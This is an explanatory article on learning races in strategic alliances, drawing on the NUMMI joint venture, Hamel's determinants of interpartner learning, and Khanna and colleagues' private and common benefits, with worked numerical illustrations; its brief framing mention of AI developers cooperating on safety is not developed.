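# Learning races in strategic alliances: private benefits, common benefits and joint AI safety work between rivals

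## Why do competing firms form alliances that teach each other?

In a learning race, each partner tries to be the first to learn what it wants from the other. The firm that finishes first has less reason to stay in the alliance. Management researchers developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when many Western manufacturers had Japanese partners and some suspected they had trained a competitor. Rival AI developers face a similar problem when they consider working together on safety.

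Such a race takes place within a strategic alliance, which is an agreement between independent firms to pool resources or develop something together. The definition in Ariño, de la Torre and Ring (2001), *Roles Played by Relational Trust in Strategic Alliances*, adds that the partners pursue private as well as common interests, and that they do so in contested markets where the outcome of the work is uncertain. An alliance can take almost any legal form, from a licence or a long-term supply contract to a joint venture, in which the partners jointly own a separate company. In a database described by Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996) in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, 23% of alliances were joint ventures, 22% were joint development agreements, which need no new company, and 19% were licences.

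The joint venture discussed most often in this literature is a car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors (GM) had closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened two years later as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. According to Toyota's announcement (1984), GM and Toyota each took half of the new company and appointed four of its eight directors. The company was to build about 200,000 small cars a year and to close within twelve years of starting production. Toyota added that the two firms planned no other cooperation. The two largest carmakers in the world continued to compete for the same buyers outside the venture.

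In a learning alliance, a main aim of the partners is to acquire knowledge or skills. Firms also cooperate for other reasons. Mowery and colleagues list sharing the cost and risk of development, entering foreign markets quickly, settling technical standards, and coordinating with competitors to gain market power. Most alliances mix several of these aims, so there is no sharp line between learning alliances and other kinds. Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000), in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances*, cite the view that learning is an unspoken goal of every firm that enters an alliance. If that is right, a firm that joined only to share costs may be in a learning race without knowing it.

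### Buying, hiring or building alone

A firm may ally with a competitor to learn a skill it lacks, because developing the skill alone is often too slow or too expensive, even for a very large company. Mark Hogan, a GM vice president, told a meeting of antitrust lawyers in 1998 that GM was "neither big enough nor smart enough" to do everything it wanted alone (Hogan 1999, *The General Motors-Toyota Joint Venture*). GM did not know how to build a small car at a profit, for example, according to John Shook's *Was NUMMI a Success?* (2009). Shook joined Toyota in 1983 to work on its side of the joint venture with GM.

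The firm could also try to buy the skill, but a contract of sale has to specify what the seller will deliver, which is difficult here. Mowery and colleagues point out that a firm's technological capabilities often rest on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it, and that neither side can be certain beforehand how well those capabilities will perform elsewhere. Agreeing on a price is also difficult. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) repeat an older argument that markets for information fail because a buyer who lacks the knowledge cannot judge what it is worth, and a self-interested seller will take advantage of that.

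A firm can avoid some of this by hiring experts, engaging consultants or acquiring a whole company, but outside experts do not know how the firm works. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can integrate complex technical knowledge only if it already has competent staff who understand its routines and particular needs, and much of that understanding comes only from working there. They cite research that found that new technical staff took considerable time to become integrated, particularly in product and process development.

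An alliance partly avoids each difficulty. The partners do not have to describe the skill completely in advance, because their staff work side by side and can sort out the details as they go. They also do not have to set an exact price for it, because each can offer its own knowledge as part of the exchange. Mowery and colleagues describe alliances as a cross between a market and a single firm, in which the partners keep some of the incentives of independent traders but gain some of the monitoring and administrative control that a manager has over an employee.

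### Know-how, and the ability to absorb it

Whether an alliance is worth the trouble depends on what the firm wants to learn. *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology* (Kogut and Zander, 1992) divides a firm's knowledge into information, such as who knows what, and know-how, such as how to organise a research team. Kale and colleagues sharpen this distinction. They define information as knowledge that people can write down and pass on without loss to anyone who understands the language or notation. Know-how is practical skill that is hard to write down and therefore hard to transfer, even between two departments of one company.

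The cord at NUMMI shows the difference between having information and being able to use it. In Toyota's plants, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call the team leader, and the assembly line stops if they cannot fix the problem within 60 seconds. Any carmaker could learn this rule from a description and hang a cord above its own line. But the cord is useful only where workers can judge which faults justify stopping the line and supervisors want to hear about them. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that Toyota's own managers had "heavy arguments" over whether to install the cord in California, because they wondered whether workers would pull it just to get a rest. The old GM plant had worked on different principles, and one employee remembered reporting a missing bolt and being told off by the supervisor for holding things up.

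People learn this kind of judgement mainly from other people. Kale and colleagues describe two stages. A firm must first find out where in the partner's organisation the expertise is and who has it, which is seldom obvious from outside. Its staff then need repeated, direct contact with those people, so that they can try something, get it wrong and ask again. Toyota planned for this from the start. In its 1984 announcement, it promised training in Japan for the employees who would fill key production jobs.

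In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, Gary Convis, who came from Ford to run manufacturing at NUMMI, calls the idea that the Americans could have learned as much without the Japanese "absurd". Convis may have been inclined to speak well of a partner in a successful joint venture, but the article's research team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, also judged that GM would have failed if it had tried to remake the plant on its own with its old workforce. The team's members took jobs on the assembly line for four months and logged more than a thousand hours of observation.

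Some firms learn far more than others from the same contact with a partner. Cohen and Levinthal coined the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They trace it largely to what the firm already knows. Their argument starts with individuals. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what various programming concepts were for. The same principle applies to companies, although the engineer who meets the partner may not be the one who can use the idea, so the knowledge also has to be passed on within the company. Research and development (R&D) therefore both produces new knowledge and keeps the firm able to understand other people's.

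Cohen and Levinthal tested this on data from more than 1,300 lines of business. They reasoned that if firms do R&D partly to learn, they should spend more of their revenue on it where outside knowledge is valuable but hard to absorb. Basic science is harder for a firm to absorb than applied science, which is closer to its immediate needs. R&D spending did respond more strongly to the relevance of basic science than to that of applied science, though computer science, an applied field, behaved more like a basic one. The evidence is indirect because it measures spending, not learning, but it suggests that companies act as though they have to pay for the capacity to learn.

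Cohen and Levinthal warn firms in fast-moving fields that joining a cooperative venture is not enough to benefit from it, because each participant must also invest in its own ability to use the results. A firm that stops investing may fall so far behind that it no longer notices which developments it is missing, a condition they call lockout.

The other consequence is that, if firms learn best when they already have related knowledge, the firm best equipped to learn from a carmaker is another carmaker. This partly explains why competitors in particular end up teaching each other. Mowery and colleagues use similar reasoning to predict that partners whose technologies already overlap will absorb more from each other. A firm's closest rival can therefore learn the most from it, but can also use that knowledge to do it the most damage. A furniture company could have toured Fremont for a year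 without harming Toyota, but it would not have learned much about building cars.

### Borrowing a skill and keeping it

A firm can benefit from a partner's skill without learning it. Suppose one flatmate cooks for both and the other repairs both bicycles. Each has access to the other's skill, meaning the use of a skill that stays with its owner, and this can go on for years. Now suppose the one who repairs bicycles starts to spend time in the kitchen, asks questions and takes over the cooking on Sundays. After some months this flatmate has made the skill their own, which is called internalisation, while the other still cannot mend a puncture. The flatmate who has learned to cook no longer needs the arrangement and can move out.

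Some firms form alliances to internalise a partner's skills, and others only to gain access to them. Mowery and colleagues give the example of an alliance in which one firm designs an advanced semiconductor and the other manufactures it. The two may need to exchange only enough written information to coordinate their work, and neither has to learn the other's trade. Over time each may specialise further, so that they know less of each other's business than when they began. The same researchers used patent citations to track partners' technological overlap and found that it shrank in a substantial share of alliances. So not every joint project is a learning race. But one partner may be content with access while the other is internalising, and for a while it is hard for either to tell which the other is doing.

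Firms join a learning alliance to learn from each other, so learning from a partner is not in itself a breach of faith. Opportunism means pursuing one's own gain at the partner's expense, against the spirit or the letter of the agreement. In learning alliances it usually takes the form that Kale and colleagues describe, in which a firm absorbs or steals know-how that its partner regards as its own and meant to keep. This is hard to police because an engineer who spends a year with a partner's engineers, learning what the agreement covers, will also pick up other knowledge and cannot give it back afterwards.

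Some firms felt they had found this out too late. Mowery and colleagues quote an American executive's complaint about a twenty-year alliance with a Japanese company: "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology". The executive added that the company was now a challenger outside Japan. Mowery and colleagues caution that such anecdotes may not represent the wider experience of American and Japanese partners. The caution is fair, because an executive who has lost ground to a former partner has reason to blame that partner. The complaint does show a fear of training a competitor, and that fear can change how openly a firm behaves whether or not it is well founded.

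Know-how passes through close contact, so a firm that wants to learn must let its people mix with the partner's people, but that contact also exposes know-how the firm would like to keep to itself. Kale and colleagues call this the tension between "trying to learn and trying to protect". *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* argues that being a good partner invites exploitation by anyone who wants the largest possible share of what the alliance learns, and that such exploitation reduces the joint learning, leaving less to share.

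Both partners at NUMMI were in this position. GM wanted to learn Toyota's manufacturing methods, and Toyota wanted to learn how to manage American workers and run a plant in the United States. Toyota hoped to protect its skill in designing small cars and managing suppliers, while GM hoped to protect its skill in managing American dealerships. The design and dealership skills were fairly easy to protect, because Toyota could hand over a finished design without teaching GM how to design the next one, and GM could market the cars without explaining how it managed its dealers. Toyota's supplier management was harder to protect, because the plant used Toyota's methods with its suppliers and GM's staff could watch.

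Partners with the same opportunity to learn may not learn the same amount. In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (1991), the management scholar Gary Hamel analysed nine international alliances in detail and concluded that some partners are better at learning than others. If he is right, the next questions are why one partner learns more than the other and what happens to the alliance once it has.

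## How does one partner learn more than the other?

In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel used grounded theory to answer this question from the nine alliances. A researcher using this method starts with cases instead of a hypothesis, compares them, and builds an explanation that fits what the people in them did.

Talking to people inside an alliance can reveal details that no database of alliances records. A researcher may notice that one firm's engineers ask for more drawings than they need, or that nobody at the other firm has told the staff what to keep to themselves. These details help explain how something happens, but nine alliances, however carefully chosen, cannot show what share of all alliances turn into races. An explanation fitted to those nine needs testing on other cases, which later researchers tried to do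 with statistics. Hindsight can also distort managers' accounts. Managers whose company did worse may remember the partner as more cunning than it was, and those whose company did better may remember planning what happened mostly by luck.

Hamel concluded that process may matter more than structure in deciding who learns what. Structure means the alliance's legal form and how ownership is divided. Process means the partners' daily conduct, such as who visits whom and who asks the questions. Hamel's conclusion seems to conflict with Mowery and colleagues' finding that alliances with shared ownership transfer more technological capability than alliances based on contracts alone. Both could be right, since shared ownership may increase the total capability transferred between two firms while their daily conduct decides which gains more.

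In Hamel's account, what a firm learns depends on whether it means to learn (its intent), how open its partner is (the partner's transparency) and how well it can take in what it sees (its receptivity).

### Intent

Hamel defined intent as a firm's initial tendency to see collaboration as a chance to learn. According to Liu and Zhang (2014), in *Learning in International Strategic Alliances*, Hamel found that most Western firms instead wanted to use the partner's skill in place of one they lacked, which Hamel called substitution. Their Japanese partners seemed to aim explicitly to internalise the skill, so that they could use it across the whole company and not only in the alliance's product.

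Hamel, Yves Doz and C. K. Prahalad recorded both attitudes in one venture in *Collaborate with Your Competitors—and Win*, a 1989 Harvard Business Review article. The American manager described a comfortable relationship in which the Japanese partner manufactured and the American one distributed, and saw no reason to invest in manufacturing while the supply was secure. An executive on the Japanese side told employees that collaboration was "second best", and that it would be worse still if, after four years, they could not do what their partner could.

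The American manager's view was reasonable, since relying on a partner that manufactures well is often cheaper than building a factory and can suit both firms for decades. The danger was that the Americans saw the alliance as a settled division of labour while their partner was working to a deadline.

It is much less clear that nationality explains the difference. Hamel also suggested that British firms shared the arrogance of American ones and that French firms came close to Japanese ones in their ability to learn. Mowery and colleagues call these "extraordinarily broad generalizations from minimal evidence". They do mention a 1988 survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield suggesting that Japanese firms were better than American firms at turning outside technology into commercial products. A stronger intent to learn could explain that result, but so could better engineering or factories.

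Hamel, Doz and Prahalad observed that in several alliances where the Japanese partner emerged stronger, it had made a greater effort to learn. But to know whether the effort made the difference, we would also need to look at alliances in which a firm tried hard to learn and learned little.

### Transparency

A firm that intends to learn can still learn little if its partner is not transparent. Liu and Zhang cite research on joint ventures between American and Chinese companies, in which the Chinese partners wanted to learn advanced Western technology but failed because the Americans protected it.

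Hamel used transparency to mean how "knowable" a firm is to its partner. Some later work, including *Determinants of inter-partner learning in an alliance between a national sporting organisation*, a thesis on an alliance in sport, uses the word more narrowly to mean a firm's willingness to share. But a firm that is unwilling to share can still be easy to learn from if its partner's staff work close enough to watch what it does, and a firm that is willing to teach can be hard to learn from because its best people cannot explain what they do.

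Liu and Zhang relay a list of factors that affect transparency, including the design of the points where the two organisations meet. If every request goes through a single office, the partner sees only what that office decides to send, whereas engineers who share a floor with the partner's engineers can see almost everything. Attitudes towards outsiders also matter, since a company whose staff don't readily talk to visitors gives away less without needing rules.

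Companies find it harder to control how closely individual employees guard what they know. An engineer proud of a clever solution may explain it to any visitor who admires it, whatever the lawyers have agreed. For this reason the 1989 article, as summarised by CBS News, advised firms to brief employees at all levels, not just the managers who negotiate with the partner.

The last item on the list is how fast each firm builds new skills. A firm that improves faster than its partner can copy is hard to catch even if it hides nothing, because by the time the partner has mastered a method, the firm may have replaced it. This protection lasts only while the firm stays ahead, and it fails if the firm stops investing in its own skills because its partner already has them.

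### Receptivity

A firm with an open partner still has to be able to learn. Hamel's concept of receptivity includes both the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described and the firm's attitude. A company that has led its industry for decades may have excellent engineers and still doubt that a newcomer has anything to teach it.

What individuals learn also has to reach the rest of the company. A GM manager who had worked at NUMMI might understand exactly when a worker should stop the line. For GM's other plants to benefit, that manager had to persuade colleagues who had never seen the practice work, and GM then had to change its training, its rules for supervisors and perhaps the way it judged a plant's output. Liu and Zhang describe the same path, from the individual to the group and then to the organisation's systems and procedures. They argue that a firm gains very little from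 knowledge that stays with individuals.

One study examined six information technology companies in Taiwan, where suppliers had moved from assembling simple products to designing sophisticated ones, partly by learning from their multinational customers. The companies did better when they both acquired knowledge and built it into their own routines. Six companies are a small basis for a general rule, but the result is consistent with Hamel's view that contact with a skilled partner is only the first step in learning.

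No single determinant is enough. Eager and capable engineers learn nothing from a partner that shows them nothing, and access to an open factory is no use to visitors who do not care how it works. A firm can therefore get ahead of its partner by learning faster or by making itself harder to learn from.

### From learning to bargaining power

Each partner's bargaining power depends on how much the other needs it, and learning changes that need. Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, develop this argument mainly for a foreign company that enters a country with a local partner because it does not know the country well.

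Suppose a foreign brewer forms a joint venture with a local distributor, and the venture earns 10 million a year. At first neither could earn anything in that market without the other, because the distributor has no beer and the brewer does not know which wholesalers pay their bills or how to get a licence. They have equal bargaining power, so each takes 5 million.

After three years the brewer's managers know the wholesalers and the licensing officials, so the brewer could now earn 6 million a year on its own. This is its outside option, meaning what it would earn if it left the alliance now with what it has learned so far. The distributor has not learned to brew, so its outside option is still zero. The brewer will no longer accept 5 million. Together the firms earn 4 million more than they could apart, and if they split that evenly, the brewer gets 8 million and the distributor gets 2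 million. The venture sells the same beer and makes the same profit as before, but the distributor has lost more than half its income.

If the brewer keeps learning until it could earn more than 10 million alone, the distributor cannot keep it in the venture, even by offering it the whole profit.

The terms depend on the difference between what each partner could earn alone. If the distributor had learned to brew and the brewer had learned to distribute, so that each could earn 4 million alone, they would go back to an even split. This is why Hamel's finding was about asymmetries in learning. A firm can learn a great deal from an alliance and still end up with worse terms because its partner has learned more.

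Inkpen and Beamish argue that once a partner has learned enough to stop depending on the other, the original bargain is obsolete. They define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them did not plan and regards as premature. The new split between the brewer and the distributor would probably count as instability, even though the venture survives it. NUMMI's closure would not have counted if it had followed the schedule its owners set at the start.

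Inkpen and Beamish proposed a theoretical framework to explain why international joint ventures are often unstable, a pattern other researchers had already documented. Learning is a plausible reason, but joint ventures also break up because a market shrinks, a government changes its rules or a new chief executive wants the money for something else, so an observer cannot tell from the break-up alone what caused it.

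### The slow learner

The distributor now has little to bargain with, and the brewer may leave. It could offer something more, such as introductions to its oldest customers or records of what each one buys, which might keep the brewer interested for another year. But with those customers the brewer could earn 8 million alone, and the distributor's share would fall from 2 million to 1 million at the next negotiation. Each concession makes sense when the alternative is to lose the beer at once, but it weakens the distributor's position in the next negotiation.

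Hamel, Doz and Prahalad warned about this sort of decline in 1989. *Entry mode dynamics 2*, a 2009 textbook chapter about their article, calls it a "vicious cycle of dependency". It often starts long before anyone feels threatened, with a decision like that of the American manager who saw no reason to invest in manufacturing. The firm saves money and the partner gets more practice. After some years the firm has fewer people who understand manufacturing, which makes it harder to learn from the partner or replace it. When the partner asks to take over the next stage of the work, perhaps designing components, the firm may have no good reason to refuse.

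Work can pass to a partner in this way without any trap. Liu and Zhang report that multinational companies handed their suppliers manufacturing first, and then more of the product design and research. Many of those companies may have been content with this, since it freed them to concentrate on what they did best. Such a company has become dependent on its supplier if it can neither take the work elsewhere nor go back to doing it itself.

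The 1989 article's remedy was for a firm to keep developing its own skills independently of the alliance. In the example, the distributor should have started learning about brewing, or found a second brewer, while it still had 5 million a year to spend.

### Why a long alliance may be a failure

An alliance may last a long time because one partner has done badly out of it and would lose too much by leaving. The American executive who complained of having trained a Japanese competitor was talking about an alliance of twenty years. Judged only by how long it lasted, it would have seemed one of the more successful partnerships of its time.

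An alliance can also end early because it succeeded. If the brewer and the distributor had each learned enough to earn 6 million alone, they would earn a combined 12 million apart and only 10 million together, so they would separate, and both would be richer than when they started.

This is why Hamel concluded that stability and longevity may be the wrong measures of success. Hamel, Doz and Prahalad also doubted that harmony was a good measure. According to a CBS News summary, they thought occasional conflict might be the best evidence that an alliance benefits both sides. Presumably a firm that never objects has either stopped paying attention or has no power to object. But conflict may also mean that the alliance is badly run, so it isn't a very reliable measure either.

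*Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) gives some statistical support for separating an alliance's duration from how much its partners learn. It found an inverted-U relation between the two, with more learning in longer alliances up to a point and less beyond it. Partners may need time to get to know each other's work, and those who stay together after learning what they came for may be staying for other reasons. The curve alone cannot confirm this explanation.

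Survival is still a fair test of an alliance meant to share costs or supply a market. If the partners want to learn, judging the alliance requires comparing what each firm could do before it with what each can do after. That change is much harder to measure than how long the alliance lasted, and the result may differ between partners.

### When both partners try to win

The 1989 article advised firms to learn as much as possible from a rival and to give away as little as possible. That may be good advice for a firm whose partner doesn't follow it. If both partners follow it, each sends people to learn from the other, but neither learns much because both share as little as they can.

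*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (Rikard Larsson and colleagues, 1998) describes five strategies that combine a firm's receptivity, or how readily it learns from its partner, with its transparency, or how much it shows its partner. A firm that collaborates is high in both, and one that compromises is moderate in both. A firm that competes is highly receptive but not transparent, one that accommodates is highly transparent but not receptive, and one that avoids is neither.

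What a firm learns depends on its partner's strategy as well as its own. The table illustrates this with a simple calculation that is not part of Larsson and colleagues' framework. It scores receptivity and transparency as 2 if high, 1 if moderate and 0 if absent, then multiplies the learner's receptivity by the partner's transparency. Each cell shows how much the firm on the left learns from the firm at the top.

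| Learner's strategy | Partner collaborates | Partner competes | Partner compromises | Partner accommodates | Partner avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Competition | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Accommodation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two collaborating firms learn 4 each, the most any pair can achieve. If a collaborator meets a competitor, the competitor still learns 4 but the collaborator learns nothing, so a good partner risks being exploited. Two competitors learn nothing, even though both entered the alliance to learn.

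Two compromising firms are each half as open and half as receptive as two collaborators, but they learn only a quarter as much (1 each instead of 4), because a firm's learning is its own receptivity multiplied by its partner's openness. A compromiser and a collaborator learn 2 each. When a compromiser is paired with a competitor, the competitor learns 2 and the compromiser learns nothing.

An accommodating firm is useful to any partner that wants to learn, but it learns nothing in return. A collaborator or a competitor scores 4 for learning from it, and a compromiser scores 2. Two accommodating firms learn nothing from each other, because both are open but neither tries to learn. A firm that practises avoidance neither learns nor teaches, so both partners score zero in any pair that includes one.

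The dilemma is visible in the first two rows, which are identical. In this calculation, a firm's openness affects only what its partner learns, not what the firm itself learns. If the partner is a rival that will use the knowledge against it, the firm does better to hide what it knows, whichever strategy the partner has chosen. If the partner reasons the same way, both drop from 4 to 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It arises here as long as each firm values what it learns more than it minds what its rival learns. If the firms mind each other's progress more than they value their own, they lose nothing they wanted by both being secretive, and they would have done better not to form the alliance.

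Real alliances differ from the table in at least two ways. First, the calculation counts only knowledge each firm already has, but Larsson and colleagues are also concerned with what partners develop together. Secrecy reduces that too, since a problem may go unsolved if one firm hides its half. Second, strategies change over time. A collaborator that gets nothing back for six months will probably become less open, so a competitor's advantage may not last. The prospect of losing that advantage gives the competitor a reason to share more at the start.

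According to *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, power, suspicion and opportunism can hinder joint learning. Previous dealings between the partners, trust, a long-term outlook and high stakes in the learning are likely to help. Larsson and colleagues found partial support for their framework in earlier case studies and surveys. They could not test it fully because earlier researchers had often studied either the partners' receptiveness or their transparency, but not both, and had seldom followed how one firm's strategy changed in response to the other's.

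Hamel explains how one partner outlearns the other and why the winner can then demand more, but not when a partner has reason to race in the first place. The same two firms might race in one alliance and cooperate patiently in another. The brewer became a threat to the distributor because it could apply what it had learned without the distributor's help. If it had learned only how to get more out of the distributor's warehouses and lorries, it would have had good reason to stay.

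## What is the difference between private and common benefits?

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) argue in *The dynamics of learning alliances* that whether partners race depends on the kinds of gain each can expect. They call a gain that one partner makes alone a private benefit, and a gain the partners make together a common benefit. Their main claim is that partners compete hardest when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones.

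Florian Kapmeier relays more detailed definitions in *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*. A firm earns a private benefit on its own, by picking up skills from its partner and applying them to its operations in fields unrelated to the alliance. A common benefit comes from "the collective application of the learning that both firms go through" in the alliance, and a firm earns it in the parts of its business related to the alliance. Any savings GM made by using Toyota's methods in another GM plant were a private benefit, while profits on the small cars from Fremont were a common benefit. The partners may earn different amounts from a common benefit.

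The two kinds of benefit give firms different reasons to invest in learning. A firm can start collecting a private benefit as soon as it has learned the skill, even if its partner has learned nothing. A common benefit depends on what both have learned, so a firm that finishes early has a reason to help the other catch up. Kapmeier describes the extreme case, in which the partners can earn only common benefits. They do best to decide together how many people to commit, as a single firm would, and they commit more after completing the first stage because the project is then worth more.

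### Relative scope

How much a firm can gain privately depends on its business outside the alliance. Khanna and colleagues describe this with the term "relative scope", the overlap between the markets an alliance covers and all the markets in which a partner is active. Relative scope can differ between partners, because the same alliance may cover nearly all of a small firm's business and very little of a large firm's.

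Suppose the partners in an alliance learn a skill worth 5 million a year (an invented figure) in each market where a firm uses it, and the alliance covers one market. One partner is a conglomerate active in ten markets, including the alliance's. It gains 5 million in common benefits from the alliance's market and 45 million in private benefits from the other nine, so its ratio of private to common benefits is 9 to 1. The other partner is a specialist active in the alliance's market and one other. It gains 5 million in common benefits and 5 million in private benefits, a ratio of 1 to 1.

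In general, if a firm is active in *n* markets and the alliance covers *k* of them, the firm's relative scope *s* is *k*/*n*. Its ratio of private to common benefits is (*n* − *k*)/*k*, or (1 − *s*)/*s*. The conglomerate's relative scope is 0.1 and the specialist's is 0.5. The formula holds only if the skill is worth the same in every market, which is seldom true of real skills.

The conglomerate has more reason to learn than the specialist. The skill is worth 50 million a year to the conglomerate and 10 million to the specialist, so the conglomerate can justify spending up to five times as much on learning, perhaps by sending more engineers or better ones.

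The conglomerate may also have more reason to leave once it has learned the skill. Suppose only the engineers who worked in the alliance can introduce the skill in a firm's other markets, and they cannot do so until they leave. Each year its engineers stay, the conglomerate earns 5 million from the alliance and gives up 45 million elsewhere. The specialist earns 5 million and gives up 5 million. Here the ratio of private to common benefits is the cost of staying divided by the gain from staying. The conglomerate should pull its engineers out as soon as they have learned enough, while the specialist gains nothing by leaving.

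This result depends on the engineers being unable to do both jobs. If they could train colleagues at weekends, the conglomerate could use the skill in its nine other markets and still stay in the alliance for the remaining 5 million. So a high ratio always gives a firm a reason to learn quickly, but a reason to leave only if staying interferes with using the skill elsewhere.

This is why Khanna and colleagues argue that a firm's opportunities outside an alliance crucially affect what it does inside. The conglomerate and the specialist could sign the same contract, send equally capable people and still behave differently. GM was in Fremont largely because it had many other plants to improve. Toyota could likewise use its new experience of managing American workers in any American plant it later built for itself.

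A firm's relative scope can change while the alliance itself stays the same. Kapmeier points out that relative scope falls when a firm enters new markets outside the alliance. If the specialist bought a company active in eight further markets where it could use the skill, its ratio would rise from 1:1 to 9:1. The engineers working in the alliance might not hear about the purchase until it was public, but their employer would now have much more to gain from what they were learning.

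Relative scope may also explain why some of the firms Hamel studied meant to internalise a partner's skills while others were content to use them. The firms that meant to internalise the skills may have had more places to use them. A partner can check a firm's scope more easily than its intent, because annual reports usually list a company's businesses but not what its engineers have been told to learn. The list is an imperfect guide, because a firm may be planning to enter a market that it hasn't announced.

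### Widening or narrowing the alliance

So far the alliance has covered one market, but the partners can choose its scope. In a companion paper, *The Scope of Alliances* (1998), Tarun Khanna calls this one of the most important decisions alliance managers make and argues that academics had paid too little attention to it. Changing the scope changes the mix of private and common benefits, and therefore each partner's incentive to invest in learning.

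The table continues the illustration for the conglomerate, assuming that it still earns 5 million a year in each market whether or not the alliance covers that market.

| Markets the alliance covers | Relative scope | Private benefit (millions a year) | Common benefit (millions a year) | Private to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 45 | 5 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 1 to 1 |
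| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 0 to 1 |

The conglomerate's total gain is 50 million in every row. As the alliance widens, more of that gain depends on continued cooperation, so the conglomerate has less reason to leave. In practice it might refuse to widen the alliance, because it would have to let the specialist into businesses it now runs alone, and probably share the profits. Each partner would also see more of what the other knows.

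Narrowing the alliance can make a race more likely. If the alliance covered only half of one market, the conglomerate would gain 2.5 million in common benefits and 47.5 million in private benefits, a private-to-common ratio of 19 to 1. It would learn the same skill as before but have less reason to stay afterwards.

However, a narrower alliance may also teach less. If the specialist can supply a finished component and keep its engineers at home, as Toyota could with its car designs, the conglomerate may learn nothing it can use in its other nine markets, in which case its private benefit drops to zero. A firm that narrows a project to protect its know-how therefore needs to remove the work that teaches the transferable skill. If it removes only part of the shared business, it makes the ratio worse.

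*The Scope of Alliances* also applies the framework to changes within an alliance over time and to how a firm manages successive alliances. For example, a skill learned from one partner may make a firm more attractive to the next. From the first partner's point of view, that is a private benefit of their alliance, even though the firm earns it by cooperating with someone else.

Khanna contrasts this approach with transaction cost reasoning, a branch of economics largely about how to organise dealings between firms so that neither can easily cheat. Khanna starts instead with the benefits each firm can expect and where they come from. This helps to explain why a good contract may not prevent a race. The contract between the conglomerate and the specialist governs only one market, and nine-tenths of what the conglomerate stands to gain comes from other markets.

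### Gains that are hard to classify

Some private benefits do not in themselves harm the partner. Suppose a carmaker learns from its partner how to waste less paint and uses the method in its lawnmower factory, and the partner does not make lawnmowers. This gain fits the definition of a private benefit because the carmaker earns it alone and in an unrelated field. Kapmeier's later paper, *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, suggests that private benefits can be seen as a "hidden agenda", but the carmaker would have no need to hide this one. It could tell its partner about the lawnmowers during the negotiations and perhaps offer to pay for the method. The gain could still help end the alliance. If the lawnmower factory urgently needs the carmaker's best engineers, the partner loses their help, even though the carmaker has not used the partner's knowledge against it.

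The brewer's gain is much harder to classify. The brewer left the distributor and sold beer in the same market, where it earned its profit alone, so the gain was not common. But under the definition Kapmeier relays, the gain was not private either, because that market was the alliance's own field. *The Scope of Alliances* avoids this problem with a broader definition, in which common benefits go to all participants and private benefits go to only some of them. This definition suits learning races better, because taking over the alliance's own business is one of the main ways a partner may use what it has learned.

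The brewer example also shows a weakness in relative scope. Suppose the brewer sells beer only in this market. The alliance then covers its whole business, so its relative scope is 1 and the formula gives it no private benefits, which would make it an ideal partner. But a brewer that could take over the whole market, and has no other business to fall back on, may be more dangerous to the distributor than a conglomerate with nine other markets to attend to. The formula is reliable only when the firm cannot use the skill alone in the alliance's own market.

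A single figure for private benefits would combine the savings on lawnmowers with the gains from the brewer's takeover. Rai (2016) separates these kinds of gains in *A Co-opetition-Based Approach to Value Creation in Interfirm Alliances*, dividing the value that a firm gets from an alliance into common benefits, "private benefit cooperation" and "private benefit competition". ("Co-opetition" means cooperating and competing with the same firm.) "Private benefit cooperation" covers what other researchers usually call private benefits, which would include the savings on lawnmowers. The brewer's takeover presumably belongs under "private benefit competition".

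Rai turned this division into a 17-item questionnaire scale and tested it with data from 155 firms in five research-intensive, high-technology sectors in India. The firms had taken part in 288 alliances, with varying degrees of competition between the partners. The three kinds of benefit proved statistically distinct, so researchers who measure only one kind of private benefit may miss part of what a firm gains. The scale relies on what firms are willing to report, and a firm that has profited at its partner's expense has some reason to play that down. The result also comes from one country and a few industries, although firms in such industries have a lot to learn from each other.

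Benefits are also harder to classify in larger groups. Suppose five firms develop a battery for cars, and two of them also build a lorry together that uses it. Neither of the two earns the profit on the lorry alone, but the other three firms get none of it. Khanna's broader definition makes this profit a private benefit, because it goes to only some of the participants. Between the two lorry makers, though, it works like a common benefit, because each needs the other to build the lorry. They have little reason to race each other and may have good reason to leave the group together. The members of a group of five therefore need to know which of them could do without the rest, as well as how each firm's private benefits compare with what all five earn in common.

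Some researchers have departed from the 1998 definitions. Arslan (2017), in *The interplay of competitive and cooperative behavior and differential benefits in alliances*, connects private benefits with competitive behaviour and describes misappropriating a partner's resources as a key source of them. The savings on lawnmowers would fit that description poorly, since the carmaker took nothing that its partner wanted to keep. A finding about private benefits in one paper may therefore not apply to private benefits as another paper defines them. Pateli and Lioukas (2012) observe that researchers often study common and private benefits but that the relationship between them "remains blurred".

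### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not show how large the benefits are. If every figure for the conglomerate were ten times larger, it would gain 450 million privately and 50 million in common, and its ratio would still be 9 to 1. Suppose that staying in the alliance costs 20 million a year, and that the conglomerate can use the skill elsewhere whether it stays or leaves. With a common benefit of 5 million, it would lose 15 million a year by staying, so it would leave. With a common benefit of 50 million, it would gain 30 million a year by staying, so it would stay, even though the ratio is the same.

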